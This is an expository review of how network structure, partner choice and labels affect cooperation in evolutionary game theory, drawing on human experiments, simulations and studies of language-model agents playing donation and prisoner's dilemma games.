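In a donation game, Q* equals b/c. For the Spanish payoffs, Q* is 17/3, or about 5.67, which is well above the lattice's four neighbours per player. A poor choice of payoffs therefore cannot explain the result in Spain.

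Group size explains one of the other failures. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with a Q* of 5 for a lattice with four neighbours, and took the low cooperation that followed as evidence against Rand and colleagues. But the threshold is close to k, the number of neighbours, only in large populations. For 16 people with four neighbours each, the threshold is 7 under the formula for finite networks with equal degrees, so a Q* of 5 was too low. The table lists the thresholds from this formula for the main experiments.

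| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | Ratio (b/c or Q*) | Ratio needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Low |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Fell to about 30% |
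| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Fell to about 30% |

The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes death-birth updating and weak selection, which do not describe people well. It still classifies every experiment in the table correctly except the one in Spain.

Rand and colleagues give two possible reasons for that exception. The Spanish experiment ran each network only once, so it provides just two independent observations. The players were also 17 or 18 years old and may have experimented more than adults would. Experimenting breaks up clusters, because a cooperator surrounded by cooperators may defect. In Rand and colleagues' groups with b/c above k, cooperators in that position defected 5.1% of the time. At that rate, the b/c ratio required in theory rises from 4 to 4.99 for people with four neighbours. According to the fits for the Spanish lattice,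 the students defected about 42% of the time in the same position, which is too often for clusters to last long, whatever the payoffs.

The game's payoffs may have contributed to the high rate of switching. A student with four cooperating neighbours earned 28 points by cooperating and 40 by defecting, a gain of 43%. In the three combinations where Rand and colleagues found stable cooperation, the gain from defecting was between 20% and 33%. A defector surrounded by defectors could also switch to cooperation without losing points in the Spanish game, but would have lost 10 points per neighbour on the ring.

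However, the weak dilemma used in Spain is hard to reconcile with the break-even explanation. Cooperators there could never lose points, so people who cooperate whenever it leaves them no worse off should have continued, but most did not. An experiment with adults on several large lattices, using donation-game payoffs and different values of b/c, would help separate the effects of age, network size and payoffs. Until then, the evidence that a fixed network can sustain human cooperation comes from rings of a few dozen people at most.

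### Language models on a ring

In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. They used groups of 8 and 25 agents, ran each setting five times and told every agent to pretend to be a human in a laboratory.

GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the benefit or number of neighbours, and tended to settle into a two-round cycle. With two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when partners changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did.

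The title of Han and colleagues' paper is too sweeping for GPT-4. On fixed rings, GPT-4 cooperated at high rates when there were few neighbours and the benefit was large, and its cooperation dropped sharply as neighbours were added. Han and colleagues observe that it tended to cooperate when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was at least the number of neighbours (k). But defectors earned more than cooperators in every network condition, whereas the theory relies on cooperators earning more. GPT-4's cooperation therefore did not depend on clusters that gave cooperators higher payoffs.

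GPT-4 did respond strongly to its neighbours' choices, as a conditional cooperator would. In a further test, Han and colleagues gave a single agent four cooperating neighbours and replaced them with defectors in stages. GPT-4 cooperated at a high rate at first and almost never once three of the four neighbours were defecting. Both models are now old, and their behaviour when told to imitate a human reveals little about how agents act when they pursue a user's goals.

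### Language models in the Spanish experiment

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reran the 2012 experiment with nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used the original networks, payoffs and sequence of reshuffled partners. In each round, an agent saw its neighbours' last choices and adjusted earnings, then chose a colour.

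The models behaved very differently on the lattice, even though they had identical incentives. Qwen3 32B cooperated most. Changing a model's alignment training also changed how much its agents cooperated. The researchers used a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average cooperation rate was closest to the students', so its resemblance to people in overall cooperation is partly a result of that choice.

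The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Condition | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Heterogeneous network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Heterogeneous network, new neighbours each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

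As with the students, cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, and was about the same on both fixed networks. Keeping the same neighbours raised the agents' cooperation by about five percentage points on the lattice but lowered it by about five on the heterogeneous network. These agents saw only the previous round, so they could not carry lessons from one phase to the next as the students could.

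On the lattice, the Llama agents, all copies of one model, differed little in how often they cooperated. If 625 agents each cooperated at random with a probability of 29.1% for 51 rounds, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of about 0.064. The standard deviation was 0.069 for the Llama agents and 0.170 for the students, who ranged from people who hardly ever cooperated to people who nearly always did. Qwen3 agents also varied little. Sampling each agent's temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) from a range of values did not make the agents more varied.

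Although their averages were similar, the agents and the students also followed different decision rules. The agents' responses to neighbours were often steeper than the students' and were not linear. After defecting on the lattice, the agents became more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, whereas the students became less likely. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose at random, some measures of variety and timing moved closer to the human data, but the decision rules still did not match.

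People and language models cooperated at much the same rate on a lattice and on a heterogeneous network, but they reacted differently to what their neighbours did. This difference matters more for predicting networks of AI agents than the similar averages do, because a different payoff or a few persistent defectors could affect the two populations differently. Grujić and Lenaerts isolated the effect of payoff information for people, but this study did not do so for language models, so it is still unknown whether the agents copied successful neighbours.

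### Selection among prompts

An operator can spread successful behaviour among LLM agents by keeping the prompts that perform well and discarding the rest, even if the agents don't copy one another. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this kind of selection in an experiment where 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks. Each agent follows a strategy written in ordinary English, French or Hindi, and the prompts replicate and mutate over 100 generations.

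Cooperation persisted on every network and in every language, and scale-free networks sustained the most. Cooperation swung between extremes on the star network and on the complete network, in which every agent is linked to every other. Populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, those prompted in French fluctuated most, and those prompted in English kept a balanced mix of strategies.

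In most of the networks, cooperation went together with higher fitness, the measure of success that governs replication. The exceptions were the star and the complete network. Under the death-birth theory, neither of these networks favors cooperation, however large the benefit. The oscillations make sense on both networks because a new prompt at the hub of a 50-agent star changes all 49 relationships at once, and nothing on a complete network shields a group of cooperators from a defecting strategy.

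The results are encouraging but match theory only loosely. In a repeated game, prompts can lead agents to reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperation can survive on a complete network without help from network structure. A positive correlation between cooperation and fitness can also be misleading, because mutual cooperation yields higher payoffs than mutual defection and so raises the average payoff in generations with more cooperation. Selection favours cooperators only if they do better than defectors in the same generation.

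Replication restores the step that was missing among the Spanish students, since a strategy's payoff now decides whether it spreads. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation with built-in pairwise imitation, in which LLM agents reproduced the cooperation dynamics of mathematical models. In both cases, the copying comes from the procedure rather than the agents, so neither result shows that a language model will imitate a successful neighbour on its own.

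Selection among prompts is also not enough for network reciprocity, which requires copying to follow much the same links as interaction. An operator who copies the best-performing prompt from a public ranking breaks this condition, because the prompt may come from an agent that the operator's own agent has never dealt with. The condition would hold more closely in a company whose agents mostly deal with one another and whose staff reuse prompts from teams they work with.

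## Links that agents can make and break

On the fixed networks in these experiments, a player with a defecting neighbour could either accept the loss or defect in return. Elsewhere, people can often leave. Partner choice means deciding whom to deal with on the basis of how they have behaved, by keeping or seeking links to cooperators and dropping links to defectors. (Choosing partners by a label, such as a group name, is a different matter.)

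Partner choice differs from punishment, which in game theory means lowering one's own payoff to reduce someone else's. A cooperator that leaves a defector loses nothing and saves c in every later round, because the defector gave nothing back. Partner choice also differs from reciprocity towards a fixed partner, where an agent answers defection with defection but keeps the link, so the pair may return to cooperation or stay stuck in mutual defection. Dropping a link affects only the defector, whereas defecting in return can also hurt cooperating neighbours.

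### When defection stops paying

Suppose that b = 3c and that a cooperator and a defector each start with ten cooperating partners. The cooperator keeps all ten. The defector loses 20% of its remaining partners after each round and finds no new ones. The table gives payoffs in units of c.

| Round | Defector's partners | Defector's payoff this round | Defector's total | Cooperator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
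| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 54 | 40 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 73.2 | 60 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 15.4 | 88.6 | 80 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 100.8 | 100 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 9.8 | 110.7 | 120 |

The defector earns less per round from round 3 onwards, but its total stays ahead until round 6. Defection therefore pays in a short game and loses in a long one. If another round follows with probability w, and each partner leaves a defector with probability r between rounds, cooperating gives the higher expected total when

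r > c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)).

With b = 3c and w = 0.8, partners must leave at a rate above 12.5% per round.

### The speed of links and the speed of strategies

In the example, the defector never changes its strategy and nobody copies it. In their 2006 model of adjustable social ties, Santos and colleagues let strategies and links change together. Their main simulations had 1,000 agents with 30 randomly placed links each, and half of the agents started as cooperators. The outcome depended on W, the average number of link reviews per strategy update.

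In a strategy update, a random agent compares its total payoff with a random neighbour's and may copy that neighbour. In a link review, what happens depends on the two agents at the ends of the link:

- If both cooperate, the link stays.
- If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay. The cooperator's chance of leaving rises with its payoff relative to the defector's.
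- If both defect, both want to leave. One of them keeps the link and points it at someone else, and the better-paid agent is more likely to be the one that does.

An agent that leaves a partner connects to a random neighbour of that partner. This is reasonable for an agent that knows only its surroundings, because defectors also look for cooperators and so tend to have some nearby. The rule also keeps the network connected, since the agent can still reach its old partner through the new one and no agent can lose its last link. The model can therefore show whether cooperation spreads, but not whether partner choice splits a population into separate parts.

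Payoffs influenced each decision only slightly. With b = 2c, c = 1 and equal numbers of cooperating and defecting neighbours, a cooperator with 30 links earns 0 and a defector with 30 links earns 30. The cooperator then has a 46% chance of moving its link away from the defector. Partner choice still helps cooperators, because links between two cooperators never move, while links between cooperators and defectors often do.

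Without link reviews, cooperation died out, as it would in a well-mixed population. Once W exceeded about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors, although b was only twice c. Under the b/c > k rule for fixed networks, b would have to be more than 30 times c.

At a W of 4, each link comes up for review only about once for every four times an agent reconsiders its strategy, because the 1,000 agents share 15,000 links. This assumes that all links are equally likely to come up. The required W rises with the number of links per agent, because there are more bad links to replace. It falls when payoffs have less influence on decisions, which gives cooperators more time to find one another before they copy defectors.

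The simulations also produced hubs. Near the critical W, the few surviving cooperators attracted many links, and the most connected agent had more links than at other values of W. At higher values, defectors disappeared before the links became so unequal. On the scale-free networks discussed earlier, hubs that existed before play began helped cooperation spread, but in these simulations cooperation also helped create the hubs.

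Santos and colleagues had all agents adjust their links at the same speed. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues let this speed evolve in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), and competition between cooperators and defectors led to an arms race in how quickly agents adjusted.

### Four kinds of network, nearly 800 people

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested whether people use partner choice in this way, recruiting nearly 800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) describe the design in detail and reanalyse the data in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*.

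Groups averaged 20 people, and a random 20% of all possible links existed at the start, which gave each person about four neighbours. In each round, a player chose either to spend 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or to spend nothing. Players saw what each neighbour had chosen but not what the neighbour had earned. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

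In two of the four conditions, the program picked some pairs of players after each round. One member of each pair learned what the other had just done and could then break the link between them, or make one if there was none.

| Condition | Links after each round | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No change | Fell |
| Reshuffled | New random neighbours for everyone | Fell |
| Slowly changing | 10% of pairs reviewed | Fell |
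| Quickly changing | 30% of pairs reviewed | Stayed high |

The decline on the fixed network fits the theory, because the benefit-to-cost ratio was 2 and the formula for finite networks requires a ratio of 6 for 20 people with four neighbours each. The decline under reshuffling shows that changing links does not help by itself. In simulations, random change can even harm cooperation. *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games* (Antonioni and Tomassini, 2011) reports that, on networks grown by preferential attachment, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma vanished when links changed at random as often as agents revised their strategies.

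People in the quickly changing condition tended to break links with defectors and form links with cooperators. The chance of gaining partners probably mattered more than the threat of losing them. With b = 2c and w = 0.8, the formula above requires partners to leave a defector at a rate above 25% per round. But each link came up for review in only 30% of rounds, and the defector's partner decided in half of those cases, so the rate could not exceed 15%.

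A typical player started with no link to about 15 other people. In the quickly changing condition, others at first had about 2.3 chances per round to link to that player, but only about 0.6 chances to drop them. In the slowly changing condition, both figures were a third as high. Jordan and colleagues report that early reviews created far more links than they broke, and that the numbers created and broken balanced by round 5.

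Partner choice may also have changed people's behaviour. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), players who had not cooperated were twice as likely to start cooperating after others had cut them off. But the experimenters did not choose who was cut off, so those players may have differed from other defectors.

Jordan and colleagues argue that when links change quickly, defectors have a reason to start cooperating even among other defectors, because cooperating attracts new partners. They expected this mainly in the early rounds, while people were still making many links. Over the whole game, however, a defector's odds of switching to cooperation on the quickly changing network were 4.4 times as high when all neighbours had cooperated as when none had, compared with 2.2 times on the fixed network.

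### Clusters that people build themselves

Cooperators on a fixed network depend on the clusters it happens to provide, but they can build their own when links can change. In *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) report experiments that placed a total of 2,675 people in either clustered or random networks. Initial clustering predicted cooperation when links were fixed but not when participants could change them.

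Melamed and colleagues also separated partner choice from reputation, which earlier experiments had combined. In Rand and colleagues' design, players learned how a stranger had treated others before deciding whether to make a link. Melamed and colleagues found high cooperation even without this information when players could change their links.

In one condition of the study, people on a fixed network could choose separately how to treat each neighbour, and they cooperated as much as people on changeable networks, according to Northwestern University's summary. Players in the 2011 experiment had to treat all their neighbours the same way, so they could single out a defector only by breaking the link. This restriction may therefore explain part of the advantage of partner choice in that experiment. AI agents that handle each client separately can already single out a defector without changing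 their links.

### Cooperators build a network and defectors break it

Links can also change without anyone rejecting a defector. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) describes a model in which a newcomer joins at every step and a random agent disappears along with its links. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring agents with high total payoffs, and copies its strategy except for a rare error. It then links to the role model with probability p and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability q.

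One of their simulations used 100 agents, b = 3c, p = 0.6, q = 0.85 and an error rate of one in 10,000. It went through a repeating cycle:

1. Cooperators with many links earn the most, so newcomers copy them and take over most of their links. The network becomes dense.
2. An error produces a defector. With 40 cooperating neighbours and c = 1, it earns 120, while a cooperator in the same position earns 80. At the strength of selection in this simulation, that makes the defector about 1.5 times as likely to be the next role model. It also lowers its neighbours' payoffs, and defection spreads quickly.
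3. Once everyone defects, all payoffs are zero and newcomers no longer favour well-connected role models. If agents have k links on average, a newcomer adds about 0.6 + 0.85k links while the departing agent removes k. The network therefore shrinks until k is about 4, and it breaks into many parts.
4. Another error produces a cooperator, which at first earns no more than anyone else and less than any defector linked to it. But if a newcomer happens to copy it and link to it, the two can earn 2 each from one another, while defectors elsewhere earn nothing. Further newcomers copy them, slowly at first, and the network grows back along with cooperation.

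The network broke up only after defectors had taken over, so a manager watching the number of connections would have noticed the problem late. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, found an earlier signal in related simulations. As the risk of collapse grew, the population took longer on average to eliminate a single defector.

Fragmentation could also protect cooperation. With q = 0.6, cooperators lived in several separate groups, and defection in one group could not easily spread to the others. Switches between full cooperation and full defection were about a hundred times rarer than with q = 0.75. But the agents had few links, so they earned little. Total payoffs were highest near the value of q at which collapses were most frequent. When q came close to 1, the network resembled a well-mixed population and defectors dominated.

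Cavaliere and colleagues also derived a threshold for weak selection in large populations. Cooperators are more common than defectors on average when

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²)/(2v + v²), with v = N(1 − q).

For 100 agents and q = 0.85, this gives a threshold of about 1.07. The simulated population had a ratio of 3 and still collapsed repeatedly, so a network can favour cooperation on average without making it last.

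### When cooperation makes agents less selective

The way agents form links may itself evolve. Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, simulated a population of 100 individuals. A newborn always links to its parent, links to each of the parent's partners with one probability, and links to each other individual with another. It inherits both probabilities from its parent, with small random changes. A cooperator pays a fixed cost of 0.5 and divides a fixed benefit, 2 in the main example, equally among its partners.

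At first, newborns link to each stranger with a probability of 0.1%, so fewer than one in ten makes any such link. Families stay together, cooperators mostly help other cooperators, and cooperation spreads. But when nearly everyone cooperates, a link to almost anyone is beneficial. Individuals that link to more strangers earn more and leave more offspring, so random linking becomes common. Cooperators then help defectors almost as often as they help each other, and defectors take over.

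Unlike in Cavaliere and colleagues' model, the network did not return to the state that favoured cooperation. Random linking kept increasing after the collapse, though selection for it was weaker. Each individual gained from an extra link, but together these links removed the separation that cooperation depended on.

Akçay found that charging individuals for every link could prevent the collapse by discouraging links to strangers. In Masuda's simulations, such a charge removed the advantage of hubs, so a charge can hurt cooperation on one network and protect it on another. In Akçay's model, with a benefit of 2, a charge of 0.4 per link produced more cooperation than no charge, but lower average fitness. Raising the benefit of cooperation increased the incentive to link at random, so preventing the collapse required a higher charge.

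In both models, links change regardless of whether the partner cooperates. Agents can't choose to leave defectors, so neither model contradicts the experiments with people. The incentive Akçay describes could still weaken partner choice over time. When nearly everyone cooperates, checking a stranger's record seldom changes the decision, so agents may stop checking. Games that last five rounds on average are too short to show whether people would stop too.

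### Language models that choose their partners

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents play a game much like Rand and colleagues'. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could keep or remove an existing link, or add a new one, knowing what the other agent had just done.

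The agents ran on four small, freely available models. In some groups, all eight agents used the same model, and in others each model controlled two agents. The table shows how often agents cooperated for each type of starting network.

| Model | Group | Small-world | Preferential attachment | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Same model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral | Mixed | 94% | 100% | 100% |
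| Llama 3 | Same model | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | Mixed | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | Same model | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 | Mixed | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | Same model | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Phi-3 | Mixed | 28% | 31% | 37% |

Fardnia and colleagues conclude that random networks promote cooperation, but the networks they compared also differed in density. The mixed groups had only eight agents, and those on the small-world network started with an average of 6.25 of seven possible links, which made that network almost complete. The averages were 3.5 under preferential attachment and 2.5 on the random network.

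Density affected how long agents could afford to cooperate. An agent with six partners spends 30 cents each time it cooperates, so if nobody cooperates in return, it runs out of money after three rounds and the program forces it to defect. An agent with two partners can continue for ten rounds. Gemma 3 and Phi-3 may therefore have cooperated more on random networks because agents there had fewer links, and the program may have forced some of their defections on other networks.

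Groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain links, while groups of Gemma 3 agents lost them. Partner choice would produce this pattern, but the experiment had no condition with fixed links, so it cannot show whether being able to change partners made agents more cooperative. The prompts also had a large effect. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when told to maximise society's wealth.

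Mistral and Phi-3 differed widely in every setting, and an experiment with eight agents can show differences that large. But a network that small has little room for hubs or separate communities, so it cannot show how they develop. The models are also much weaker than those that most agents now use.

### Knowing whom to leave, and having somewhere to go

The defector in the opening example lost because it could not replace its partners. Suppose instead that it finds m new cooperating partners each round and still loses 20% of those it has. Its number of partners settles at 5m, and it earns 15m in units of c. The cooperator earns 20, so the defector stays ahead permanently if it finds more than 1.33 new partners per round. Partner choice therefore needs some way to stop defectors from moving on to people who don't know them.

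*Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* describes information about reputation and the ability to change links quickly as important determinants of cooperation in theoretical models. But *Know Thy Neighbor* reports that costly information can hurt cooperation on networks whose links can change.

In Rogers's *Cooperation in anonymous dynamic social networks*, cooperation can survive without reputations because cooperators accumulate partners over time, while defectors have to keep starting over. Agents need only recognise their current partners. They know nothing about a new partner's past, so a defector can start again with a clean record. An operator can easily give a rejected AI agent a clean record by restarting it under a new name. The renamed agent loses its old partners, but that loss may not deter its operator if the agent can contact thousands of strangers a day.

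Agents that leave a defector also need to find a better partner. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* considers a rule under which players keep a cooperating partner and leave a defecting one. As its title indicates, defectors persist alongside cooperators. One likely reason is that cooperators who find each other stay together, so the players still looking for a partner are disproportionately defectors.

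In a star network, the outer agents have no alternative to the hub. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to depend on the same few models or service providers, which may put those agents in a similar position. A provider could then give its clients less and less without losing them, as long as what they still get is worth more to them than having no provider.

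## Sorting by conduct and sorting by label

To choose partners by their conduct, agents need to know something about what those partners have done. Agents without that knowledge may go by a label that is easier to observe, such as an accent, a team name or the company that runs the other agent. Sorting by label groups agents who share one, whether or not they cooperate.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

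The examples in the table involve red and blue agents. In each one, a single form of sorting occurs without the other three.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily | A tendency to link with those who resemble oneself | Agents link to their own colour slightly more often than chance, but the colours stay mixed, cooperate equally often and treat each other alike |
| Assortment | Cooperators meet cooperators more often than chance would have it | Agents ignore colour and copy their neighbours, so cooperators gather in patches |
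| Segregation | Groups occupy largely separate parts of the network | A company puts red and blue agents in separate offices, and both colours are equally cooperative towards everyone |
| In-group favouritism | Cooperating more with one's own group than with others | Agents meet at random and help only partners of their own colour |

Some researchers also use "homophily" for favouritism. Flaig and Houy (2021), in *Random tags can sustain high heterophily levels*, apply it to agents that cooperate with their own label and defect against others. Di Stefano, Scatà and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Role of Homophily in Human Cooperation*, separate homophily from social influence, which makes linked people more alike. If friends share opinions, a single snapshot of their network generally cannot show whether homophily or influence is responsible.

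Segregation can also persist after favouritism ends. In *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, Traulsen and Claussen (2004) simulated red and blue agents on a lattice, each with eight neighbours. Tolerant agents helped everyone, intolerant ones helped only agents of their own colour, and all copied the colour and tolerance of the neighbour with the highest payoff. The colours separated even though no agent chose its neighbours. An index of segregation reached 0.715, compared with 0.273 for randomly placed colours.

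Traulsen and Claussen then let agents anticipate their neighbours' next strategies. Agents became tolerant if they expected cooperation, and intolerant if at least two neighbours were about to exploit them. When the cost of cooperation was less than 40% of its benefit, agents came to help both colours, yet the index stayed at 0.719. This cooperation across the border was stable only when all agents updated simultaneously.

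### When sorting by conduct pays

*Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) uses a simple model of sorting by conduct. With probability r, an agent meets its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If a fraction x of the population cooperates:

- A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x.
- A defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x.

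The two differ by r for every value of x, so the earlier condition for the donation game, b(x₁ − x₂) > c, becomes rb > c.

Suppose r = 0.4 and b = 3c. If half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets cooperators 70% of the time and earns 1.1c, while a defector meets them 30% of the time and earns 0.9c. If only a tenth cooperates, the payoffs are 0.38c and 0.18c. The cooperator earns 0.2c more in both cases, so cooperation can spread even from a small minority. With r = 0.3, the cooperator would earn 0.1c less than the defector.

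The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, but *Evolution of Cooperation* explains that r does not have to come from kinship. It also does not have to be set in advance. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* calculates r from the groups that moving agents form in simulations, and reports that cooperators increase when rb > c.

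According to *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, assortment can make cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma but not in every two-player game. If two partners do best by taking different jobs, for example, meeting one's own type is a disadvantage.

*Positive negative selective assortment* distinguishes structural assortment, which local copying and local interaction produce together, from selective assortment, in which an agent chooses among a few candidates based on their strategies or a reliable proxy for them. A label can serve as that proxy only while it predicts conduct.

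### A label that defectors can adopt

Suppose half of a large population is red and half is blue, and agents meet only others of their own colour. 90% of red agents and 10% of blue agents cooperate with everyone they meet. A cooperator then meets cooperators 82% of the time, and a defector meets them 18% of the time. The difference, r, is 0.64, so cooperators do comfortably better than defectors on average when b = 3c.

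However, a red defector earns 2.7c per meeting and a blue one only 0.3c, so blue defectors have a strong reason to turn red if they can. Once just over a quarter of them have, r falls below one third and cooperation is no longer advantageous. Once two thirds have turned red, r is about 0.06. Agents still sort strictly by colour, but colour is now only weakly related to conduct.

Biologists distinguish labels by how closely they are tied to conduct. With a "green beard", the same gene produces a visible mark and makes its bearer help others who have it. With the "armpit effect", separate genes control the mark and the helping, so a defector can carry the mark and exploit those who help anyone with it. Flaig and Houy note that natural examples of green-beard genes are rare and disputed.

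They also simulated agents whose labels did not determine their conduct. Each agent had one of two labels and played its eight neighbours on a 50 × 50 lattice. New agents inherited a nearby agent's strategy, apart from mutations, and received either that agent's label or a random one. When agents inherited labels and the benefit was large, those that favoured their own label formed patches and dominated.

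With random labels this advantage disappeared, and unconditional cooperators dominated when the benefit was large. The lattice alone kept cooperators together. When the benefit was 4.2 times the cost, agents that helped only those with the *other* label made up about 40% of the population, compared with about 10% when labels were inherited. That result held only in a narrow range of settings, and not when agents had four neighbours instead of eight.

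### Helping strangers with similar tags

The best-known argument that labels can sustain cooperation by themselves comes from Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*. Their simulation had 100 agents, with no network, memory or reputations. Each agent had a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others could see, and a tolerance. Both were random at the start. Every generation had the same steps:

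1. Each agent meets three others at random. It helps those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. Helping costs 0.1 and gives the recipient 1.
2. Each agent compares its score with that of another random agent, and the higher scorer's tag and tolerance go into the next generation.
3. One offspring in ten, on average, gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance.

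In 30 runs of 30,000 generations each, agents helped in 73.6% of meetings. The rate was below 5% with only one or two meetings per generation. It also fell as the cost of helping rose, to 24.7% at a cost of 0.5 and 2.2% at 0.6.

Helping fell and recovered in a cycle that the average doesn't show. At first, agents with low tolerance did best because they received help from tolerant agents and gave little in return. In a typical run, the rate of helping fell from 67% to 43% within 70 generations. Agents with nearly identical tags then multiplied until they made up 75% to 80% of the population, and helping recovered.

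Tolerance in such a group slowly drifted upwards. Eventually a mutant appeared that was similar enough to receive the group's help but too intolerant to return it. Its descendants replaced the old group and helped one another, and the cycle began again. Cooperation was high because one label at a time took over most of the population, and different groups never learned to help each other.

Critics objected that the model forced agents with identical tags to cooperate, because tolerance could not fall below zero. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) let agents refuse everyone, and helping almost disappeared. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model and made several other small changes. The table shows the results with three meetings per generation and a cost of 0.1.

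| Version of the model | Meetings in which agents helped |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.6% |
| Agents may refuse even those with the same tag | 1.48% |
| The difference in tags must be smaller than the tolerance, not equal to it | 0% |
| Offspring inherit tags with slight errors | 1.5% to 5.1%, depending on how the model settles ties |
| Tolerance is always zero, and chance settles ties | 75.3% |

In the last version, agents help only those with tags identical to their own, and they cooperate slightly more than in the original. Tolerance of agents with merely similar tags therefore contributed little. Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model shows only that compulsory help among agents with identical tags can sustain cooperation if the tags replicate exactly, a narrower finding than originally claimed.

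Riolo and colleagues replied that Roberts and Sherratt's version was strongly biased towards mutants that never help. With less bias, they still found cooperation under some conditions, depending partly on how much a helper gives up and the number of meetings. Both sides accepted that defectors can invade any group. Cooperation in the population then depends on new groups of helpers forming as fast as old ones collapse. Labels that are hard to copy, such as a language or accent, may slow the collapse.

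### Ethnocentric strategies

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) used a model in which agents can refuse to help their own group. It has four colours of agent on a 50 × 50 lattice. Each agent inherits one rule for its own colour and another for all other colours, which gives four strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only one's own colour, or help only other colours. They called agents that help only their own colour ethnocentric. Each period goes as follows:

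1. A newcomer with a random colour and strategy settles on an empty square.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing and plays its four neighbours. Giving help lowers this chance by one percentage point, and receiving help raises it by three.
3. Agents reproduce with the resulting probability if there is an empty square next to them. Offspring inherit colour and strategy, apart from rare mutations.
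4. Each agent dies with a probability of 10%.

About three quarters of the agents ended up ethnocentric, compared with the one quarter expected by chance. The strategy's advantage appears at the border between two colours. Suppose a red ethnocentric agent has three neighbours like itself and one blue neighbour that helps everyone. The red agent gains six points from its own side and three from the blue agent, which raises its chance of reproducing to 21%. The blue agent also gains six points from its own side but loses one by helping the red agent, so its chance is 17%.

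Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, disputed that this explains group loyalty. Because offspring settle next to their parents, neighbours of the same colour are mostly close relatives, so colour is a rough guide to kinship. Jansson found that agents that recognised kin more accurately outcompeted ethnocentric ones. The model may therefore show that evolution favours helping relatives, which biologists already knew.

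When Bausch (2015) removed the groups from the model in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, more cooperation evolved. This suggests that local interaction sustained cooperation by protecting the cooperators, while the colour labels gave them a reason to withhold help from others.

*The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* reports that ethnocentrism also depends on mobility, diminishing as agents move more. The study supports its simulations with survey data from the 50 US states. In states where more residents had been born elsewhere, fewer people agreed that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65). But state averages cannot show that moving changes anyone's attitudes.

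The game and the layout matter too. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations*, Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han (2025) simulated tagged agents playing the snowdrift game on a lattice with permanently empty squares. Many different tags and fairly scattered empty squares suppressed ethnocentrism and allowed unconditional cooperators to dominate, as long as cooperators gave up little relative to the benefit they produced.

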